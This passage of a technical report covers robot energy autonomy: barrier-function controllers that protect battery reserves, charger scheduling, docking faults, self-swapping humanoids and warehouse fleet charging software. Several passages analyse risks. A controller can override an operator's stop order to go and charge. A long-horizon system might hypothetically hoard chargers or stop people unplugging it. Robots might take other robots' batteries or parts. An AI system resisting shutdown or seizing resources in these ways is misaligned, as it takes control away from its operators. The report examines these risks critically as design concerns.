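These tests are good evidence that the controller does what the proof predicts on a flat floor, with chargers in known places and enough chargers for every robot. They provide little evidence about whether it gets more work done than a simpler rule, because neither persistification paper compares it with a distance-based threshold.

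### Sharing one charger

Hassan Fouad and Giovanni Beltrame, at Polytechnique Montréal, adapted the method for robots that share a single charger. The charger can serve only one robot at a time, so each robot must arrive with enough energy and at a different time from the others.

Their solution is to let each robot adjust its own reserve. A robot with a higher reserve goes home sooner. If the battery drains at 0.05 per cent per second, as in the corridor example, raising the reserve from 10 to 16 per cent brings the robot's arrival forward by two minutes. In Fouad and Beltrame (2021), in *Multi-robot energy autonomy with wind and constrained resources*, each robot predicts its arrival time T from its charge and drain rate, and every pair of robots i and j has a barrier function

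h = log(|Tᵢ − Tⱼ| / δ)

where δ is the required gap between arrivals. This is zero when the two arrivals are exactly δ apart and negative when they are closer.

A robot might need to lower its reserve to avoid another robot's charging slot when protecting its battery requires raising it. To handle this conflict, Fouad and Beltrame have each robot coordinate only with the robot whose arrival time is closest to its own. If the adjustment would take its reserve below a fixed floor, the robot stops coordinating and keeps its reserve from falling below that floor.

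The thesis also gives a formula for how many robots one charger can serve. If N identical robots each take a time D to run down from full to the floor and a time C to recharge, then

δ ≤ (D + C)/N

and C must be no longer than δ, or one robot would arrive while another was still charging. In one set of simulations, Fouad had seven robots cover an arena of 6 by 6 metres. They took about 1,174 seconds to run down and 25 to recharge, which mimicked a battery swap. The largest possible gap was therefore about 171 seconds, and the robots kept to a required gap of 165 in the example Fouad plots.

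Fouad also tested the method on physical robots. Three wheeled robots used batteries simulated in software, and three small drones used real batteries, which a person swapped by hand during a 65-second stop. The drones had to arrive at least 220 seconds apart; the theoretical maximum for this gap was about 262 seconds. Three drones are a small test of a scheduling method, because scheduling gets harder as more robots compete for the charger.

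Later work uses similar conditions. *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025) requires each robot to keep a minimum level of energy. It also separates the robots' returns for charging by the charging time plus a buffer, so that one robot can get back to work before the next arrives.

### Robot ecology and the SlothBot

Persistification belongs to a wider programme called "robot ecology", which Egerstedt, Pauli, Notomista and colleagues set out in *Robot ecology* (2018). Ecologists study how closely an organism depends on its surroundings, and the programme applies this idea to robots that must work for long periods in changing conditions. Designers use combinations of barrier functions to set constraints that represent what the robot needs to survive, and the robot does its tasks within them. Notomista and Egerstedt argue that this approach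 suits long deployments better than a plan optimised for one goal, because such a plan depends on a precise model of the world and may fail when the world changes.

The programme's best-known robot is the SlothBot, which hangs from a cable between trees and runs on solar panels. Georgia Tech's *‘SlothBot in the Garden’ Demonstrates Hyper-Efficient Conservation Robot* announced a trial of several months at the Atlanta Botanical Garden. According to Tech Briefs' *Hyper-Efficient 'SlothBot' Uses Innovative Power Management Technology*, the robot monitors things like animals, plants and carbon dioxide levels, moves only when necessary, and finds sunlight when its batteries need charging. Notomista and Egerstedt checked their battery model against 24 hours of measurements from a robot of this design.

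Most robots in this report save energy so that they can do more. The SlothBot's job is mostly waiting, so using little energy is nearly the same as doing the job well. UCI's *Taking It Easy*, a podcast about Egerstedt's book on robot ecology, describes robots that complete their missions by spending long periods doing nothing. The SlothBot's cable also limits where it can seek power, since it can look for sunlight only along the wire, however low its battery gets.

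### What it means for the reserve to come first

Egerstedt's programme treats survival as a constraint rather than a goal. The controller solves an optimisation problem that keeps its input as close to the task's input as the energy limits allow. According to the 2018 paper, the robot will "sacrifice the task only when there is no other way" to keep its energy above the minimum, and it does so regardless of the task's value. During a rescue, Wawerla and Vaughan's robot might drain its battery completely, whereas a robot using Egerstedt's method would drive away from the person it was helping if it had no other way to stay above the minimum.

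This bound primarily protects the robot. Owners benefit because they usually want their robots back, but the controller does not check whether a particular owner does. The bound also applies when there is no task, so a persistified robot returns to charge even if its owner no longer values the work. In the corridor example, a robot 100 metres out with orders to stand still starts to leave once its charge falls below 25 per cent. If the controller receives the order as just another proposed input, it overrides the operator, so a stop that must always work has to outrank this controller.

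Still, the robot does not maximise its own survival. The controller assigns no value to energy above the limit, so if the task's input is safe at both 60 and 90 per cent charge, the robot behaves identically at both, and it leaves the charger when the task calls for it. A robot built to survive as long as possible would stay beside the charger, because every trip adds some risk. The persistified robot's demand for energy also has a ceiling. An early version of Fouad and Beltrame's controller, reprinted in the thesis, includes a separate barrier function that pushes a robot off the charger before it overcharges.

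The controller also does very little planning. Notomista and Egerstedt acknowledge that because it chooses one input at a time, their robots cannot plan when to charge. The robot moves towards energy sources that its designers have put in its model, and it cannot look for others or keep a rival away.

The barrier controller's inability to plan ahead may matter as much as the difference between a constraint and a goal. A system that had to keep its energy above a minimum at all future times, and could plan far ahead, might have reasons to collect spare chargers or to stop people unplugging the one it had, even if it placed no value on energy above the minimum. The barrier controller does neither because it only checks a formula involving its present state and speed. It is therefore hard to attribute its behaviour to the constraint alone.

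### Where the guarantee fails

The proof guarantees only that the robot will have enough energy to reach its charger, not that it will be able to charge there. If someone has parked a trolley in front of the charger in the corridor, the robot arrives with its 10 per cent reserve and, at the assumed drain, will run flat in 200 seconds unless someone moves the trolley.

An obstacle can also break the guarantee, because the simpler formulas use the straight-line distance home. A robot that starts back from 100 metres at 20 per cent and takes a detour that adds 30 metres arrives with 7 per cent. Fouad tested this in 30 simulated runs with nine obstacles in the arena. The robots often failed to keep the required gap between arrivals, but the errors were at most about a hundredth of the gap. Fouad and colleagues later replaced the straight line with a route from a path planner that updates its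 map as the robot explores, and tested this on a rover. This version still assumes that obstacles do not move.

A wrong battery model is harder for the robot to correct. Suppose the corridor robot's battery has aged and drains twice as fast as the model assumes. If it starts back from 100 metres with 20 per cent, it runs flat just as it reaches the charger. If it starts back from 200 metres with 30 per cent, which the formula also allows, it stops 50 metres short. The robot can measure its falling charge on the way back, and h turns negative, but the condition then requires a speed the motors cannot deliver.

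Designers can guard against this by assuming a faster drain, but that leaves less time for work. If they doubled the assumed rate, the robot would have to head home from 100 metres at 30 per cent instead of 20. Fouad lists the need to know the drain rate in advance as a limitation of the method, and suggests that robots could learn the rate during a mission.

Even a perfect battery model cannot make up for too few chargers. With the run-down time of 1,174 seconds from Fouad's simulation and a 25-second battery swap, the capacity formula allows up to 47 robots per charger. With a 10-minute recharge, as in the first Robotarium experiment, it allows two. Wind also lowers the limit, because robots use more energy moving against it. Fouad and Beltrame added a constant wind to a simulation of five robots circling one charger and had to cut the group to four, because some of the robots' adjustable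 reserves rose above the maximum the theory allows, a sign of overload.

The sharing method also requires every robot to have every other robot's arrival time. In Fouad's three-robot example, the second and third robots can each communicate with the first but not with each other, so both can keep the correct gap from the first and still choose the same slot. A similar clash can happen when the charger is overloaded, because each robot prioritizes staying above its battery floor over keeping to the schedule. Two robots may then arrive together, each with its guaranteed energy, and one has to wait, using what is left of its reserve.

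## Docking, fault handling and repair

A robot that reaches its charger with its reserve intact still has to connect. Docking software typically gives the robot a short list of moves, a time limit for each and a few retries. If the retries fail, the robot reports a fault and leaves the problem to a person or another program. Robots do even less of their own repair, because most have no way to remove or fit a part. Since 2025, engineers have demonstrated humanoid robots that change their own batteries and modular robots that replace a dead part, though both still need a good deal of human help.

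### The last metre to the charger

Many service robots run on ROS 2, an open-source framework for robot software, and its navigation package, Nav2. Nav2's docking server, which the company Open Navigation wrote with NVIDIA's sponsorship, divides docking into steps. The robot looks up the dock's type and position in a database and drives to a staging position in front of it, by default 0.7 metres away. There it must detect the dock, for example by recognising a printed marker. It then drives in at up to about 0.25 metres per second, continually correcting its estimate of the dock's position, and stops when it senses contact. Finally, it waits for current to flow.

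Nav2's *Docking Server* gives the default time limits, and ROS lists a code for each kind of failure.

| Step | Default time limit | Fault code |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the dock | None | 901 (not in the database) or 902 (not valid) |
| Drive to the staging position | Set in the request | 903 |
| Detect the dock | 5 seconds | 904 |
| Drive in | 30 seconds | 905 |
| Confirm charging | 5 seconds | 906 |

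If an attempt fails, the robot returns to the staging position and tries again, up to three times by default. According to a source-code comment in ROS's *Program Listing for File docking_server.hpp*, the 30-second limit also applies to backing out. The worst case therefore takes nearly four minutes: 5 seconds to detect the dock, four attempts of 35 seconds and three retreats of 30 seconds. For example, the corridor robot in the last section reaches its charger with a 10 per cent reserve, which lasts 200 seconds. In the worst case, it would run flat just as it began its fourth attempt. A designer who bases the reserve only on the distance home leaves out the energy needed for docking.

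The robot checks for charging current because it can mistake something else for its dock. If it detects contact by a jump in the current to its wheel motors, for example, a shoe in front of the dock could cause the same jump. By default, the server's collision checks ignore anything within 30 centimetres of the docking position, since the robot is supposed to touch something there. The robot would therefore stop against the shoe, find no charging current within five seconds, and back out. Designers can switch the charging check off, and Nav2's sample configuration does so. A robot that has docked correctly at an unplugged dock then reports that it is charging. Open Navigation suggests this setting for early testing and for robots that cannot yet read their battery's state.

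The docking server never searches for another source of power. If the requested dock is missing from the database, the server returns error code 901 before the robot moves. If the last retry fails, the server returns an error code to the program that requested docking and takes no further action.

How tight this bound is depends on the calling program. A docking request can name a dock in the database or supply the position and type of one that isn't in it, which is useful when nobody knows the location in advance. A separate command loads a new list of docks while the server is running. After a failure, the calling program could wait for a person or send the robot to each listed dock in turn. A later section covers a case in which a language model had to handle failed docking.

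### Finding a dock by its beams

A robot without a map needs another way to find its charger. iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, applied for a patent on one in January 2004. The European version, *Method of docking an autonomous robot* (Cohen, Ozick and colleagues, 2010), describes a robot that steers by the overlap between two infrared beams from its charging station.

The US text, iRobot's *Autonomous robot auto-docking and energy management systems and methods*, describes what the robot does at three levels of charge. At the high level, the robot cleans and keeps away from the station, because a collision could push the station somewhere the robot can't dock. At the medium level, it keeps cleaning but heads for the station if it happens to detect a signal. This is a crude form of the opportunistic charging that worked well in Wawerla's simulations. At the low level, the robot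 stops vacuuming to save energy and searches for the station, for example by following the walls.

Each homing beam carries its own code. When the robot detects a beam, it turns to keep that beam on the correct side, right or left. Where the beams overlap, it drives straight until its bumper or electrical contacts touch the station.

Unlike a robot that uses Nav2, this one responds to a low battery by searching more widely, but only for its station's coded signals. Walter's tortoises drove towards any lamp of the right brightness, whereas iRobot's station flickers its beams at 38,000 cycles per second so that sunlight and other infrared sources do not mislead the robot. If the search fails, the robot eventually stops wherever it is. iRobot suggests adding an alarm for when the charge becomes critical, and its *Tips on Where and How you should place your Roomba® Home Base®* advises owners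 to put the station in an open, uncluttered area.

### What the charging station checks

The station in iRobot's patent also limits the power it supplies. When no robot is present, its exposed contacts carry 5 volts and at most a thousandth of an ampere, which is harmless to a person or a pet. A docked robot has a known electrical resistance, which brings the voltage into a range the station recognises. The station then supplies its full charging current, up to about 1.25 amperes at no more than 22 volts. It keeps checking for the robot, at intervals ranging from a minute to less than a tenth of a second, and can shut off the current if someone knocks the robot away.

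The robot's processor must also keep sending pulses to let current into the battery, so charging stops if the software freezes and the signal stops changing. A thermal circuit breaker can prevent overheating even if the software fails. Faults therefore tend to leave the robot with less energy, which is inconvenient but safer than a charger that cannot turn off.

These safeguards protect people and equipment but would do little against deliberate theft of power. Anything with the right resistance would get the full charging voltage, unless the designer also used an optional check in which the robot and station confirm the connection through their infrared beams. iRobot had no reason to worry that a vacuum cleaner would make itself a false connector, but the same circuit would only weakly limit a machine that could make one.

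### Faults and who fixes them

iRobot's design lets the robot handle minor trouble by itself. A robot that is stuck turns on the spot, by as much as 270 degrees, or follows the edge of an obstacle until it finds a way out. If one of its wheels drops, it briefly reverses its motors and then stops them, and it returns to its previous behaviour if the wheel recovers in time. After certain warnings, such as the detection of a drop in the floor, it slows down for a set distance before returning to normal speed.

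More serious faults turn the robot off. This happens if its motors stall repeatedly or a wheel-drop or cliff sensor stays active too long, and the robot may also sound an alarm. This design puts safety ahead of self-maintenance, because a robot that has switched itself off in the middle of a room can't return to its charger and has to wait for a person, however much charge it has left.

In the patent, other upkeep happens while the robot is docked, when it can run diagnostic checks, clean its internal mechanisms and communicate with a network. The station's beams can also carry diagnostic information and new programming, and the robot then acts on the station's instructions.

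The Roomba i Series, which is already deployed, reports faults more simply. According to iRobot's *Overview of the Roomba® i Series battery and charging*, a pulsing red light means that the robot is charging but has too little energy to start cleaning, and a white swirl means that it is starting up or updating its software. If the battery is completely drained, the robot can take up to a minute to wake. The owner can tell from the light whether to wait or look for a problem, without having to understand the battery.

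Nav2's fault codes are more specific, and different codes call for different remedies. Code 901 may mean that someone needs to add the robot's dock to the database. Code 904 may mean that someone has covered the marker or moved the dock, and the likely causes of 906 include dirty contacts and a dock without power. The docking server can't fix any of these problems and can only try again and report the fault.

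Robots like these hardly need a rule about who approves spare parts, because a robot such as a vacuum cleaner can't open its own casing. Its owner or a technician decides what goes inside. Software can be changed without physical handling, so a program with access to Nav2's settings could add docks to the list or raise the retry limit, and file permissions might be all that stops it. As robots gain the ability to handle parts, their designers will need similar permissions for hardware.

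### Humanoids that change their own batteries

UBTECH, a robot maker in Shenzhen, announced on 17 July 2025 that its Walker S2 humanoid could replace its own battery without powering down. The swap takes three minutes, according to EyeShenzhen's *Walker S2 swaps its own battery without powering down* (2025), and the company called it a world first. *China debuts world's first humanoid robot that changes its own batteries* (Ngo, 2025) describes a demonstration video in which the robot walks to a charging station, removes its spent battery, puts it in a dock to charge, inserts a fresh one and returns to work. The robot can run on one battery while it changes the other, and it switches to the backup if the main battery fails.

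UBTECH says the Walker S2 robot monitors its batteries and decides whether to swap or charge them based on its task priorities.

People did most of the work that makes the swap possible. UBTECH's engineers designed a standard battery compartment and a way for the robot's two arms to work together. China Daily's *Humanoid robot Walker S2 launches autonomous battery swapping* (2025) lists both among the system's main features. The robot also depends on the station for charged batteries, and someone must install the station, connect it to the mains and replace batteries that wear out.

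Even so, battery swapping removes a physical limit. Unlike a robot vacuum, the Walker S2 has two working arms and can lift 15 kilograms, so what it can do depends more on its software and on what people leave within reach. Standard batteries may reduce the physical limits further, since a battery that fits one Walker S2 should fit another. UBTECH's demonstration doesn't show a robot taking another robot's battery, but the Walker S2's body would no longer prevent it.

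The video is good evidence that the robot can complete a swap, but a successful demonstration doesn't show how often swaps fail. AAP's *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery*, a company release from November 2025, reports orders worth more than 800 million yuan. It also credits the robot with "autonomous anomaly detection and handling", which could mean anything from retrying a swap to calling a technician. Much of the later use has been experimental. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes UBTECH's partnerships with tech giants as limited so far to pilots and concept tests. Airbus, which agreed in 2026 to buy Walker S2s for aircraft assembly, also called its project early concept testing.

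Other companies have adopted the idea. Boston Dynamics says its Atlas humanoid runs for four hours on a charge and changes its own batteries in under three minutes. At that rate, a robot working around the clock would change its batteries about six times a day. Atlas also pauses when a person comes within a certain distance, so someone standing beside the charging station could presumably delay a swap. The Decoder reported that Hyundai, which owns most of Boston Dynamics, was due to receive a first fleet in 2026, and that replacing a limb takes less than five minutes. Technicians presumably do that job, since Boston Dynamics doesn't advertise that Atlas can replace its own limbs.

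*Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* (Gonzales, August 2026) describes another humanoid that swaps its own battery. *Samsung's humanoid robot could self-swap its dual batteries* (Shaik, 2026) reports that Samsung may show a humanoid at the CES trade fair in January 2027 that can change its two battery packs in 10 minutes.

UBTECH launched the Walker S3 on 29 November 2026 and says its battery swap takes 30 seconds, a sixth of the S2's time. Faisal (2026) reports in *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries* that the S3 also runs a model that turns instructions and camera images directly into movement. It is unclear whether this model controls the battery swap. If it does, engineers can no longer rely on a fixed list of moves to limit where the robot gets its energy, and would have to limit the model's behaviour or the robot's access to batteries.

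### Robots that take in new parts

A team led from Columbia University has built robots that add and replace body parts, which goes further than a humanoid changing its battery. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science Advances* on 16 July 2025, uses the term in its title for growth that meets two conditions. First, the robot must grow by its own abilities, with no active physical help except from robots made of the same components. Second, it may receive only energy and material from outside, and the material must come as robots or robot parts.

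The team builds its robots from Truss Links, motorised bars with magnetic connectors at both ends. Each link is 28 centimetres long when contracted and can extend to 43. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards, but several links together can steer, climb and fold into new shapes.

In the main experiment, six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined to make a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it at least 66.5 per cent faster down a 10-degree slope.

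To test one of two kinds of repair, Wyder and colleagues let three shapes crawl off a 30-centimetre ledge so that the impact broke some of their magnetic connections. Each shape re-formed at least once, though several attempts failed and some links rolled away down the ramp. No link was damaged badly enough to need replacing.

The other test is closer to what a technician would call repair. When a link's battery falls below a critical level, its program makes it contract fully and pull back its magnets, so it drops off the robot. In the experiment, the tetrahedron first took hold of a replacement for its walking stick. The old link then ran this shutdown sequence, fell off and rolled down the slope. The tetrahedron toppled over twice to get into position, picked up the new link and moved off with it.

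A person controlled the robots from a keyboard in all the physical experiments, choosing commands for individual links or starting prewritten movements. The links had no sensors for finding each other. Each ran on its own battery, and the team lists a charging circuit as a possible improvement. The robots therefore repaired themselves only in the sense that no one touched them during the repair. They didn't detect the need for a part, choose one or work out how to attach it.

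The team also built the surroundings to suit the robots. It chose the slopes, the ledge and the obstacle after testing layouts in simulation, and kept adjusting the real course while the operator practised. Folding into a tetrahedron took 37 attempts in this period, and the first success came on the sixth try after the last adjustment. In a later experiment, one robot had to lift others into a tetrahedron through a slot in a raised platform. After 61 trials with various layouts, the final setup worked in three attempts out of ten. The causes of failure included operator errors, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections.

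Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes, with the links moving at random, to estimate how often the shapes would form without an operator. The diamond with a tail formed in 44.3 per cent of runs, helped by the links starting close together. The tetrahedron never formed. The team argues that it would have formed with enough time, since a person had made one with the real links, and concludes that the links could "grow" even if they acted at random. But an operator's success shows only that the shape is possible. The chance of it forming through random movement could still be negligible.

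Wyder and colleagues say that practical uses are distant but inevitable. They argue that people will not be able to maintain growing numbers of complex robots by hand, so robots will need to look after their own bodies. Columbia Engineering quotes Wyder as saying that to be truly autonomous, robots must be able to do this as well as think.

If they are right, robots may compete for parts. The team's definition limits the help that people may give a growing robot, but it doesn't limit which parts the robot may take, even if another robot is still using them. The experiments did not need a rule about taking parts because the operator decided which links to use.

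## Sharing chargers and jobs in a warehouse fleet

In a warehouse, dozens of robots may share a handful of chargers. If each one went to charge whenever its battery ran low, several could turn up at the same charger while jobs piled up elsewhere. Many warehouses therefore leave the decision to central fleet-control software, which can compare the needs of all the robots. Each robot then gets only the energy and space that the software allocates to it. But the software can also fail to meet a robot's needs, for example by keeping it too busy to charge.

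### The division of labour in VDA 5050

VDA 5050 is an interface that lets one control system run mobile robots from several makers. The VDA, Germany's car industry association, developed it with the engineering association VDMA, and VDA (2026) announced the release of version 3.0 on 20 April. The specification, *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (VDA, 2026), is a voluntary recommendation.

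Fleet control assigns orders, clears deadlocks and communicates with doors and lifts. It also manages energy, and its charging orders can interrupt transport orders. The robot works out where it is, carries out its orders and reports its state at least every 30 seconds.

A busy robot rejects new orders, so fleet control has two ways to send it to a charger. It can cancel the current order, wait for the robot to stop, and then send it to the charger. Or it can change the route in the current order. An order lists the points the robot should visit, and the robot may drive only as far as the last point fleet control has released. Fleet control can't change the released part of the route, but it can change the rest at any time, for example by adding a stop at a charger.

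The command to start charging can take effect immediately or when the robot reaches a particular point. The robot may charge at a fixed spot or while driving along a charging lane. If charging doesn't start, perhaps because the robot is misaligned with the charger, the robot reports a failure or waits for fleet control or a person to tell it to retry. A second command ends the charge, though the robot or the charger can also end it when the battery is full. The robot is responsible for preventing overcharging.

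A low battery counts as an "urgent" problem, which needs immediate attention but lets the robot continue its order and accept new ones. The robot must never clear its order because of an error. A robot at 5 per cent charge with a pallet to deliver should therefore report its battery level and leave the decision to fleet control. Notomista and Egerstedt's controller would instead override the task to protect the battery reserve.

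If the robot loses its connection, it keeps following its order up to the last released point, then has to stop. It isn't allowed to add a charger to its route, so it may sit there until the connection returns, the battery runs out or someone fetches it. Fleet control could reduce this risk by releasing the route all the way to a charger. Fleet control would then have to keep that whole stretch clear of other robots, because it must assume that the robot will drive it.

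Version 3.0 also has a hibernation mode to save power. A hibernating robot clears its order, stays still and ignores every command except the one to wake up. If its battery becomes critically low, it may wake by itself, but only to report an error.

The interface limits access to space in a similar way. A robot must ask before it enters certain zones, even if its order already includes points inside them. Fleet control can grant, queue or reject the request, and it can set an expiry time for the permission. If no answer arrives in time, the robot must treat the request as rejected. If the permission expires while the robot is inside, the robot reports a warning and follows a procedure the designers chose in advance.

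The robot's own software has to follow these rules. VDA leaves safety requirements and cybersecurity out of the interface, so protection against a faulty or hijacked robot has to come from elsewhere.

### When Open-RMF sends a robot to charge

VDA 5050 defines the messages but leaves much of the strategy to whoever builds the control system. One possible strategy is to assign jobs by bidding. *Tasks in RMF*, a guide from the Open Source Robotics Foundation, describes how this works in Open-RMF, an open-source system for coordinating several robot fleets in one building. A dispatcher announces a job, each fleet that can do it replies with a cost, and the dispatcher chooses a winner by a rule such as lowest cost or earliest finish. Individual robots don't compete for work, because a program called the fleet adapter bids for the whole fleet.

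Open-RMF has one charging rule for idle robots and another for planning jobs. The maintainer Yadunund explained both on the project's forum after a question from RDaneelOlivav (2022), in *How doe sthe automatic go to battery task work?*. When a robot is idle, a timer regularly prompts the software to estimate how much charge the trip to the charger would use. The robot leaves when

current charge − charge for the trip ≤ 1.2 × recharge threshold

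For example, if a robot has a threshold of 10 per cent and its trip uses 8 per cent, it leaves at 20 per cent charge so that it arrives with 12. With the software's default threshold of 20 per cent, it would leave at 32.

This is a distance-based threshold with a margin, but the factor of 1.2 multiplies the threshold, not the energy needed for the trip. With a 10 per cent threshold, the margin is therefore 2 percentage points however far away the charger is. If the 8 per cent trip uses a quarter more energy than predicted, the robot arrives with 10 per cent. With the same error on a trip predicted to use 30 per cent, the robot leaves at 42 per cent and arrives with 4.5 per cent.

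The planner applies the threshold to the charge it estimates the robot will have after each job. If that charge is below the threshold but the robot could do the job after recharging, the planner puts a charging task first. If even a recharged robot would end up below the threshold, the planner drops the job from that sequence. With a 10 per cent threshold, a robot at 50 per cent would have to charge before a job that uses 45 per cent, and it could never take a job that uses 95 per cent.

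A separate setting determines the battery level at which a charging task ends. The default is a full battery, but operators can lower it. They can also change how often the software checks idle robots, or switch off the automatic return to the charger, as the developer xiyuoh explained in reply to DDDWY (2024), in *Dynamic Charging*.

Open-RMF doesn't interrupt a job to charge a robot. In *Apply the Safety Factor for Retreating to Charger During Continuous Tasks*, Michael Grey, a maintainer, explained that the robot may be carrying something that makes docking physically impossible, or may be halfway through steps it has to complete without a break. He said the next generation of the software would let users specify when a robot should pause a job to charge.

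How a user divides work into tasks affects when the software can send a robot to charge. cwrx777 (2024), in *Automatic charging behaviour*, described a delivery that a user had divided into four tasks: drive to the pickup point, collect a cart, deliver it and go home. Grey warned that the software might send the robot to charge after the second task, with the cart still on top of it, and might even assign the tasks in the wrong order because it assumes they are independent. A delivery should therefore be one task. For a long patrol, where the robot carries nothing, Grey advised splitting the work into several tasks to give the planner more chances to insert a charge.

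### The robots that were too busy to charge

In December 2024, alex-roba reported a gap in this design. The software applied the factor of 1.2 only to idle robots, and these robots were never idle because each got a new small task as soon as it finished the last. The planner did check the battery before each task, but against the threshold without that factor. The chargers were far from the work, and by the time the planner inserted a charge, a robot's battery was often so low that it might not reach one.

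Each rule worked as its designers intended, but the margin failed because it depended on pauses in the work, which are rare in a busy fleet. As a result, the busiest robots never got the extra protection.

Grey agreed that the software should check the margin before each new task and opened a request to fix it. The fix arrived in version 2.12.0 on 23 February 2026, according to the change log in Open-RMF's *rmf_fleet_adapter package*. A robot now goes to its charger if it won't have enough charge for the next task. But the same index lists earlier versions (2.1.8, 2.7.2 and 2.10.1) for the Humble, Jazzy and Kilted releases of the ROS 2 robot software, so a warehouse that installs one of those packages may still have the problem. The fix also works only between tasks, so a single task that takes more energy than the planner expected can still drain the battery.

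tonydangct (2023), in *How to use recharge_threshold?*, reported another way for work to reach a robot that should be charging. New jobs went to robots with enough charge, as they should. But each new job made the software reshuffle the jobs already in the queue, and some of those could end up with a robot whose battery was low. Yadunund couldn't explain it and suggested that the software might have received a wrong battery reading. The user was running an old version that the maintainers no longer actively supported, and the discussion ended without a diagnosis.

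### Queuing for a charger

OSRF's guide assumes that every robot has its own charger. Where robots have to share, an operator can write a timetable. In one discussion, xiyuoh gave an example in which robot A has the charger from midnight until 00:50 and robot B gets it at 01:00, which leaves ten minutes for A to move away. The software follows the timetable without checking that the charger is free, so the operator has to avoid clashes. Another user in the discussion said that when two robots were near the same charger, both chose it even though other chargers were available.

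Making each robot wait until its destination is free can lead to deadlock. *Time-Ordered Ad-hoc Resource Sharing for Independent Robotic Agents* (Chakravarty, Grey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two robots that wait forever because each wants the place where the other is standing.

Version 2.9.0 of Open-RMF added a reservation system in November 2024. According to Open-RMF's *rmf_reservation_node package*, the fleet adapter sends a list of a robot's possible destinations and the distance to each, and gets a ticket. When the robot is ready to move, the adapter presents the ticket with a list of possible waiting places. The reservation software assigns the robot the nearest free destination. If none is free, it sends the robot to the nearest available waiting place, and the robot gives up its old position as it drives off.

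*Open-RMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large-Scale Robot Fleets* (Chakravarty) describes a case where robot 1 is at charger 1, robot 3 is at charger 2, and robot 2 can use either. Robot 2 joins the queues for both chargers and goes to a parking spot. When robot 3 leaves, robot 2 gets charger 2, and the software removes it from the queue for charger 1.

Both queues are first come, first served. The system also needs at least as many parking spots as robots, so that any robot can get out of the way. According to Open-RMF, deadlock should never happen if each floor has enough spots. A warehouse with 40 robots therefore needs at least 40 spots, which take up floor space that is already scarce.

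The parking spots can include chargers. In Open-RMF's demonstration, when two robots swap places, one waits at the other's charger. That's harmless with two robots, but Chakravarty describes a case in which robots need to charge while another robot is using the space for something else. The software may also start up without the robots' locations, so Open-RMF advises operators to send each robot one task at startup.

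Chakravarty lists lifts, carts and tool heads among the resources that robots compete for. Robots usually pass through a lift on their route rather than stop there, and Open-RMF has separate functions for lifts. Since version 2.9.0, these have included a timeout after which the software automatically releases a lift.

A first-come queue doesn't account for how badly a robot needs to charge. DDDWY posted a configuration for a robot with a 12-volt, 24 ampere-hour battery, a charging current of 5 amperes, and electronics that use 20 watts. Suppose two such robots shared a charger and both arrived with 20 per cent charge. The first would need 19.2 ampere-hours to fill its battery, which would take about 3 hours and 50 minutes. The second would have 57.6 watt-hours left and would run flat after about 2 hours and 53 minutes of waiting. If the first robot left after two hours, the second could start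 charging in time, but a robot keeps its reservation until it is ready to move on.

Reservations also don't control how robots move on the way to a reserved spot. When robots block each other, Open-RMF changes their paths. In *Avoiding Negotiations to the Docking, Charging, and Parking Stations*, alex-roba complained that it sometimes cleared traffic by moving a loaded robot into a charging station, where the robot couldn't dock with its load and might hit something. Grey suggested one-way lanes or a rule that lets only one robot into the area at a time. The current software can't keep a robot out of a charging station based on its load, except through an awkward workaround that treats each robot as its own fleet.

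### Planning charges in advance

Chakravarty and colleagues developed a method that considers all the requests together. Each robot offers several alternatives, each with a charger, a start time, a duration and a cost, such as the distance to drive. Write c for the cost of an alternative and x for whether the software selects it, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The software then finds

the smallest total of x × c,

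provided that each robot gets exactly one alternative and no two robots use the same charger at the same time.

For example, robot A can use charger 1, which is 40 metres away, or charger 2, which is 20 metres away. Robot B can use only charger 2, which is 30 metres away. If A requests a charger first in a first-come system, it takes the nearer one, and B has to wait while charger 1 stands empty. The new method sends A to charger 1 and B to charger 2, so they travel 70 metres in total.

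The method finds the best plan using a SAT solver, a program that either finds a way to satisfy a list of yes-or-no conditions or proves that none exists. Once it has a workable plan, it adds a condition that at least one robot must get a shorter option than before, because the total can't fall otherwise. In the example, only A has a shorter option, charger 2, but that conflicts with B. The solver finds that no plan meets all the conditions, which proves that 70 metres is the minimum.

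An extended version lets the start times vary, so robots can take turns. Designers can also add deadlines, such as a rule that a robot must have access to a charger within two hours. For the two robots with 24 ampere-hour batteries, a deadline of 2 hours and 53 minutes would make it clear at the outset that the first robot can't have a full charge.

For 40 requests with 40 alternatives each, the solver found a workable plan in less than a second, though not necessarily the best one. A simpler search, which starts with each robot's best individual option and then resolves the clashes, was faster when there were few clashes but much slower when there were many. That makes the solver more useful, since planning matters most in crowded warehouses. Chakravarty's talk presents the solver as a proof of concept, and Open-RMF currently offers the first-come queue.

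The plan is fair only if the costs are accurate. A robot that overstated the cost of every charger except one would get that one more often. Open-RMF uses distances as costs, and its robots gain nothing by misreporting them.

### What charging policies achieve

A queue determines which robot charges next, but someone still has to decide how low a robot's battery should get before it charges and how full it should be when the robot leaves. In *Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions*, Bischoff, Rinciog and Meyer (2025) compared fixed rules with learned ones in a simulation of a warehouse owned by WEPA, a maker of hygiene paper, that stores pallets in blocks on the floor. The simulation had 40 robots, three chargers and 400,000 orders over 89 days. A full charge took half an hour.

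Under the simplest rule, a robot goes to charge when its battery falls to 20 per cent and returns to work at a fixed higher level. When that level was set at 80 to 100 per cent, too many robots were charging when orders came in, and the queue of orders went over the warehouse's limit. A second rule gives robots a short charge when orders are waiting and a full one otherwise. Under "opportunity charging", robots charge fully whenever a charger is free and there is no work.

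Bischoff and colleagues also tested an interruption rule that can be added to any of these. If orders are waiting and no robot is available, any robot with more than 50 per cent charge stops charging and goes back to work. For robots that otherwise charged to 100 per cent, the rule cut the average time to complete an order by 33 per cent and the longest queue by 47 per cent.

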